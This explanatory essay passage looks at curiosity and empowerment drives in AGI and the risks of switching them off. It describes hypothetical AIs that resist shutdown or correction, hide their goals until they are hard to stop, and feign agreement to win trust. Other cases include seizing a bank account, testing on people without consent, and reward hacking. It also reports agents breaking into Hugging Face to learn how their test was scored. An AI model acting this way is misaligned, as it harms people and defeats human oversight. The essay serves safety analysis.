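Byrnes answered with an analogy from chess. AlphaZero learned to play extremely well without a built-in drive to protect its queen. Someone might think a chess program needs that drive because it might not learn to protect its queen in every situation, but it can learn from experience that losing the queen is usually bad, or work out the consequences in a particular position. Similarly, if it is obvious to us that an AI is failing to look for fire hoses, a sufficiently intelligent and self-aware AI should notice this too and correct itself.

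The chess analogy shows that a system can learn to do something important without a separate reward for it. But chess makes this learning easy, because a program that loses its queen usually loses the game soon afterwards and can immediately play again. A system that never looks into a strange result may never find out what it missed, like the chemistry system that never tried anything new in law. Byrnes's reply is therefore more convincing for a system that can recognize its own ignorance than for one that is only good at its present job.

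Jacob Cannell, who has debated the subject with Byrnes online, thinks a drive of this kind is close to a requirement for AGI. He groups curiosity with empowerment, meaning the influence that an agent's actions have over the future. Researchers can measure empowerment in bits, as the most information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what happens next. If an agent can choose among n actions with different and fully predictable results, its empowerment is

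log₂ n

An agent with eight doors that lead to eight different places has 3 bits of empowerment. It has zero bits in a cell where every action leaves it in the same place.

Cannell argues that a learner in the real world, unlike one playing an Atari game, seldom gets rewards that show how well it is doing. Understanding more and controlling more usually help with any long-term goal, so a reward for both is useful in the meantime. Cannell thinks this also explains much of human behaviour, including children's play, how quickly people learn to value money, and the pursuit of social status.

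Byrnes replied that a system doesn't need a separate drive for empowerment, because a curious system that can plan will discover that influence is useful. Despite this disagreement, Cannell, like Byrnes, wrote that developers should use these drives only as a "bootstrap" and never as an AGI's sole or final goal. He calls the drives completely unsafe on their own.

Cannell and Byrnes differ more over what happens next. Cannell expects most attempts to build a powerful AGI with some other goal to fail or to end in general power-seeking. Byrnes gave the example of a developer, Alice, who rewards an AGI both for curiosity and for increasing her bank balance. Cannell answered that once the AGI was more capable than people, its best strategy would tend to include taking control of the account, which would make Alice irrelevant.

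Empowerment seems the more dangerous of the two drives to leave in place. A switched-off agent can't influence anything, so its empowerment is zero, and a reward for empowerment gives it a direct reason to avoid being switched off. But even if Alice removed both drives, her AGI would still have a reason to take over the account, because its other reward comes from there.

### The curiosity that remains

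Byrnes lists increasing one's own knowledge, gaining money and avoiding shutdown among the instrumental goals that are useful for almost any ambitious long-term project. AI safety researchers call the tendency for different projects to lead to the same instrumental goals instrumental convergence. An AGI that wants to cure cancer has reasons to pursue all of these goals, even if nobody has rewarded it for any of them separately. Byrnes writes that people's desires for power, influence and knowledge may or may not be innate, but that an AGI can develop such desires from other goals regardless, and that this is the harder problem to solve.

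Instrumental curiosity can harm people for the same reason it is useful. An AGI developing a medicine needs to know which dose is dangerous, and the quickest way to find out might be to test the medicine on people without their consent. The AGI would have a reason to do this even if it did not find the answer interesting.

An example shows which harms removing the curiosity drive would prevent. Suppose an AGI that works on solar cells is considering three experiments, and its reward function subtracts 10 points for the harm each would cause.

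| Experiment | Task reward | Curiosity reward | Total with the drive | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating π on a hospital's computers | 0 | 15 | +5 | −10 |
| Releasing a toxic vapour to see how it spreads | 4 | 8 | +2 | −6 |
| Secretly testing a new coating on people's homes | 12 | 8 | +10 | +2 |

With the drive, the AGI would carry out all three experiments. Without it, the AGI would give up the first two but still carry out the third, because the coating is useful enough for solar cells. To prevent that experiment, the programmers would need a larger penalty for harm, or a system that gave weight to the residents' consent.

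Removing the drive would therefore help most when the rest of the reward function is nearly right. If the penalty were 100 points, the AGI would refuse all three experiments with or without the drive. If there were no penalty, removing the drive would take away the AGI's reason to do the first experiment, but it would still do the second and third.

An incident in July 2026 suggests how much harm the search for information can do. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed to do this mainly to learn how a program would score their test. We can't tell from the incident whether removing a curiosity reward would have prevented it, because how such motives arise in training is still an open question.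 METR, the research organization where Wijk and Cotra work, wants companies to investigate that question, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Values that outlast the reward

Just after β is set to zero, an AGI's value function still predicts reward from exploring, as in the earlier example of unfamiliar doors. The estimate falls only as the system explores and gets no reward. If each attempt moves the estimate a tenth of the way to zero, an estimate of 1.0 falls to 0.35 after ten attempts. But if the system never explores in that way again, the estimate stays at 1.0, however long the reward has been off.

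Even a system that does try again may stop before the old value has gone. Suppose its best alternative is worth 0.5. After it explores seven times, the estimate has fallen to 0.48, so it switches to the alternative. Its behaviour now looks like that of a system with no curiosity drive, but nearly half the old value remains. If the alternative's value later drops to 0.4, the system will start exploring again.

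The more dangerous values may be those that training never tests. It would be reckless to let an AGI take over a real data centre to see how it valued the results, so its value function would have to estimate the appeal of such a plan from its resemblance to more familiar ones. Byrnes thinks the value function is most prone to error when judging new ideas. The same rewards can also teach different values. A system that lost reward whenever someone caught it lying may have learned not to lie, or only not to get caught. Similarly, a system that earned curiosity rewards by running experiments might come to value surprises, the experiments themselves or the large computers on which it ran them. Teaching it that surprises no longer earn reward might not change how much it valued the computers.

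After setting β to zero, programmers could try to remove the old values by putting the system through many kinds of surprising experience in simulation, so that each estimate had a chance to fall. They would have to force some of this exploration, because the system would otherwise stop once another activity looked better. This might work well for familiar kinds of surprise, but a system that could tell it was in a simulation might learn only that surprises bring no reward in simulations.

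Some of the AGI's value estimates may stay above zero even after the curiosity drive is switched off. Suppose a kind of exploration used to bring 1.0 points of curiosity reward and 0.4 points of task reward for helping with solar cells. Its estimated value should fall from 1.4 to 0.4 and stay there, and after ten attempts it would be 0.75. Someone who measured 0.75 could not tell how much of it was useful and how much was left over from the old drive unless they already knew what exploration was worth to the task.

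The system may also come to value instrumental curiosity for its own sake. Byrnes notes that things that lead to desirable results tend to become desirable. A commenter on Soares's post described their own survival instinct in roughly this way, as a rule of thumb that had become a preference in its own right. They saw staying alive mainly as a way to achieve other goals, but would prefer not to die even when it made no difference to those goals. After years of benefiting from exploration, an AGI might likewise keep exploring when it had nothing to gain. If exploring then brought no task reward, continued learning should gradually correct the habit, but only in the situations where the system acted on it.

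### When to switch it off

If developers switch off the drive too early, the system may never learn enough to explore by itself. If they wait too long, they may have a capable AGI that is willing to hurt people to satisfy its curiosity. Byrnes worries that developers may have to find the right moment by trial and error, and admits he has no great answer for how to do this safely.

Developers now usually deal with unwanted behaviour by trial and error. They train a system, see what it does, and change the reward if they don't like the result. In the racing game *Coast Runners*, a boat learned to collect points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the course. Its designers could respond by turning it off and rewarding it for passing markers along the route, neither of which it could anticipate.

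Byrnes expects this method to fail once an AI is good enough at planning in the real world. If it has goals that its programmers don't share, it will plan around their attempts to correct it, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch from home. It might hide its goals until it has made itself hard to turn off. People seldom attempt a coup until they think it will succeed, so a lack of earlier resistance would not be very reassuring.

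Turning off curiosity is a correction of this kind. An AGI that values digits of π can foresee that it will calculate fewer digits if it stops valuing them. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, whether or not anyone gave it a drive to preserve its own goals. Byrnes adds that an AGI that wants something will probably also want to keep wanting it. It might try to alter its own code or, if it couldn't, control its thoughts to influence what it learned. It could also have read about plans to turn off curiosity drives, since researchers discuss them in public.

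An AGI that was curious only as a means to its other goals would have much less reason to object to losing its curiosity drive. If it cared only about solar cells, and Byrnes is right that removing the drive improves performance, it should welcome the change. The systems most likely to resist are those in which curiosity has become a strong value, and they also need the change most. Programmers could not reliably tell the two kinds of system apart by offering to remove the drive, because a deceptive system could agree in order to gain their trust.

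Byrnes describes the general problem as a handoff between two sources of safety. Early in training, an AGI has unreliable motives but is too incompetent to interfere with the training. By the time it is competent enough to interfere, it needs to be corrigible, meaning that it wants people to remain able to correct it and turn it off. Byrnes doesn't think anyone can make a highly intelligent and motivated AGI incapable of interfering. Before the handoff, programmers can turn off curiosity as long as the AGI is too weak to stop them, but afterwards they depend on its cooperation.

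Developers therefore have a reason to switch off the drive too early rather than too late. If they switch it off too early, they can go back to a saved checkpoint and let the system explore for longer, but if they wait too long, the system might not let them correct the mistake. A cautious developer could start by switching off the drive very early, and try a slightly later point only when the system turned out too weak. But each delay would bring the developer closer to the dangerous range, with no clear warning of where it began, and a company in a hurry might take larger steps.

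Trials on less capable systems would be safer. The experiment with five copies would be fairly harmless with systems that play Atari games, for instance. It might show that a system no longer needs the drive once it can transfer what it has learned from one game to another. The developers would still have to assume that the same was true of an AGI. The trials could also reveal little about whether an AGI would resist losing the drive, because an Atari-playing system doesn't know that it has a reward function.

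### How growing up is different

Nobody outside a child decides when the child will become less exploratory. Parents can encourage or discourage curiosity, but they can't directly adjust their child's brain, and if there is an innate schedule, nobody checks the result before choosing the date. Children rarely oppose the change, and it's hard to see how they could. A five-year-old doesn't know that adults find the same beach less absorbing. The change is also gradual and happens alongside many others, so by the time an older child might regret it, they have new interests.

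Copying the timing of the human decline in curiosity might also help. In Giron and colleagues' grid game, exploration fell most steeply before about age nine, while children still depended on adults and had little power. If an AGI's curiosity fell at the corresponding stage, it would fall before Byrnes's handoff. Humans presumably didn't evolve this way to make children easier to control, however.

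Most people would probably react differently if someone proposed to remove an adult's curiosity from outside. Many adults value curiosity in Soares's first sense, as part of a good life, and would refuse a pill that abolished it, even if it made them better at their jobs. *The technical alignment problem* quotes a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander in which aliens tell us that they created humanity but made a mistake, because they had meant us to eat our children. They offer to insert the missing gene. We would understand what they had intended but still fight them. A mature AGI might see the removal of its curiosity the same way.

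### Why curious adults are mostly harmless

Billions of adults have something like the curiosity drive that could make an AGI dangerous, yet they rarely hurt anyone because of it. One reason is that they have other motives as well. Someone who wonders how people behave in a burning house usually also feels horror at the thought of leaving them there. Byrnes attributes these other motives to innate social instincts, which he thinks an AGI would lack unless programmers put them in. He points out that psychopaths can be intelligent and competent even though their social drives differ greatly from most people's.

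Other people also shape what someone becomes curious about and how they pursue it. In *Curiosity Is No Solo Act*, Zurn and Bassett criticize the long tradition of treating curiosity as an individual's appetite for information, and argue that it gains its real power from relationships and shared meaning. A student learns from teachers and friends which questions matter, and usually wants their respect. An AGI might learn from people's writing what they find interesting, but that alone would not make it care what they think of it.

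People's limited power also restricts the harm their curiosity can do. A person obsessed with π can buy a few computers, but can't cover the Earth with them. In *How Curiosity Boosts Memory, Creativity, and Well-being*, Kashdan's examples of curiosity going wrong are wasting time on clickbait, scrolling through bad news and jumping from tall objects with a parachute, which mostly harm the curious person. Laws and institutions restrain people whose curiosity would do more harm to others. A doctor who wants to test a new drug on patients must generally get permission and can go to prison for doing it secretly.

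These restraints don't always work. An article in Scientific American lists people who set forests on fire, stole a tank and committed mass murder because they were bored, and argues that machines capable of boredom would misbehave too. Boredom differs from curiosity, but both can push people towards new experiences even when nothing useful will come of them. The cases are unusual and don't show how often boredom leads to harm, but they suggest that human safety depends on the restraints at least as much as on the drive being mild.

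An AGI might have few of the same restraints. It could run many copies of itself, work much faster than a person and gain access to equipment that no individual controls. The law could punish its owners, but that would deter the AGI only if it cared about them or about the consequences for its work, and expected someone to find out. Developers can limit its power by restricting its access to money, laboratories and the internet. Unlike removing the curiosity drive, these limits would also reduce the danger from instrumental curiosity, but they would make the AGI less useful.

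### Balancing the drive instead

People are mostly safe even though they stay curious, so programmers might try to balance the drive in an AGI instead of removing it. Cannell thinks an AGI will need something like human empathy, which he describes as adding other people's goals to one's own. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes distinguishes between a controlled AGI and one with social instincts, which is closer to Cannell's idea. An AGI that cared enough about the person in the burning house could stay curious about fire and still rescue them first.

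A social drive could also prevent harms that removing the curiosity drive would not. It could stop an AGI from testing a coating on people's homes, even when the test was useful, because it would count against any harmful way of getting information, whatever the information was for.

But nobody knows how to write such a drive. Engineers have used curiosity rewards, which are fairly simple, for years. Byrnes and Cannell agree that before writing a social drive, researchers would have to work out how human social instincts operate. Cannell adds that empathy depends on a learned understanding of other minds, which probably makes it more fragile than curiosity. Byrnes fears that some developers would leave the social drive out just to see what happened.

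The balance between motives can also fail as a system becomes more capable. In the example with 0.01 points for each finding, a concern for people worth 100 points would outweigh the half a point that a weak system could gain in a day, but not the 10,000 points available to a system with a data centre. Programmers would need to make the concern grow with the system's opportunities, or make it a limit that no amount of curiosity could override. Cannell considers keeping these motives in balance as capability increases to be one of the central difficulties in building an AGI.

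Programmers could try both removing the curiosity drive and adding a social motive. Removing the drive would leave the social motive with one less thing to outweigh, and the social motive, if they succeeded in adding it, would restrain the instrumental curiosity that remained. At present they know how to set β to zero, but not how to make an AGI care about the people it could learn from.
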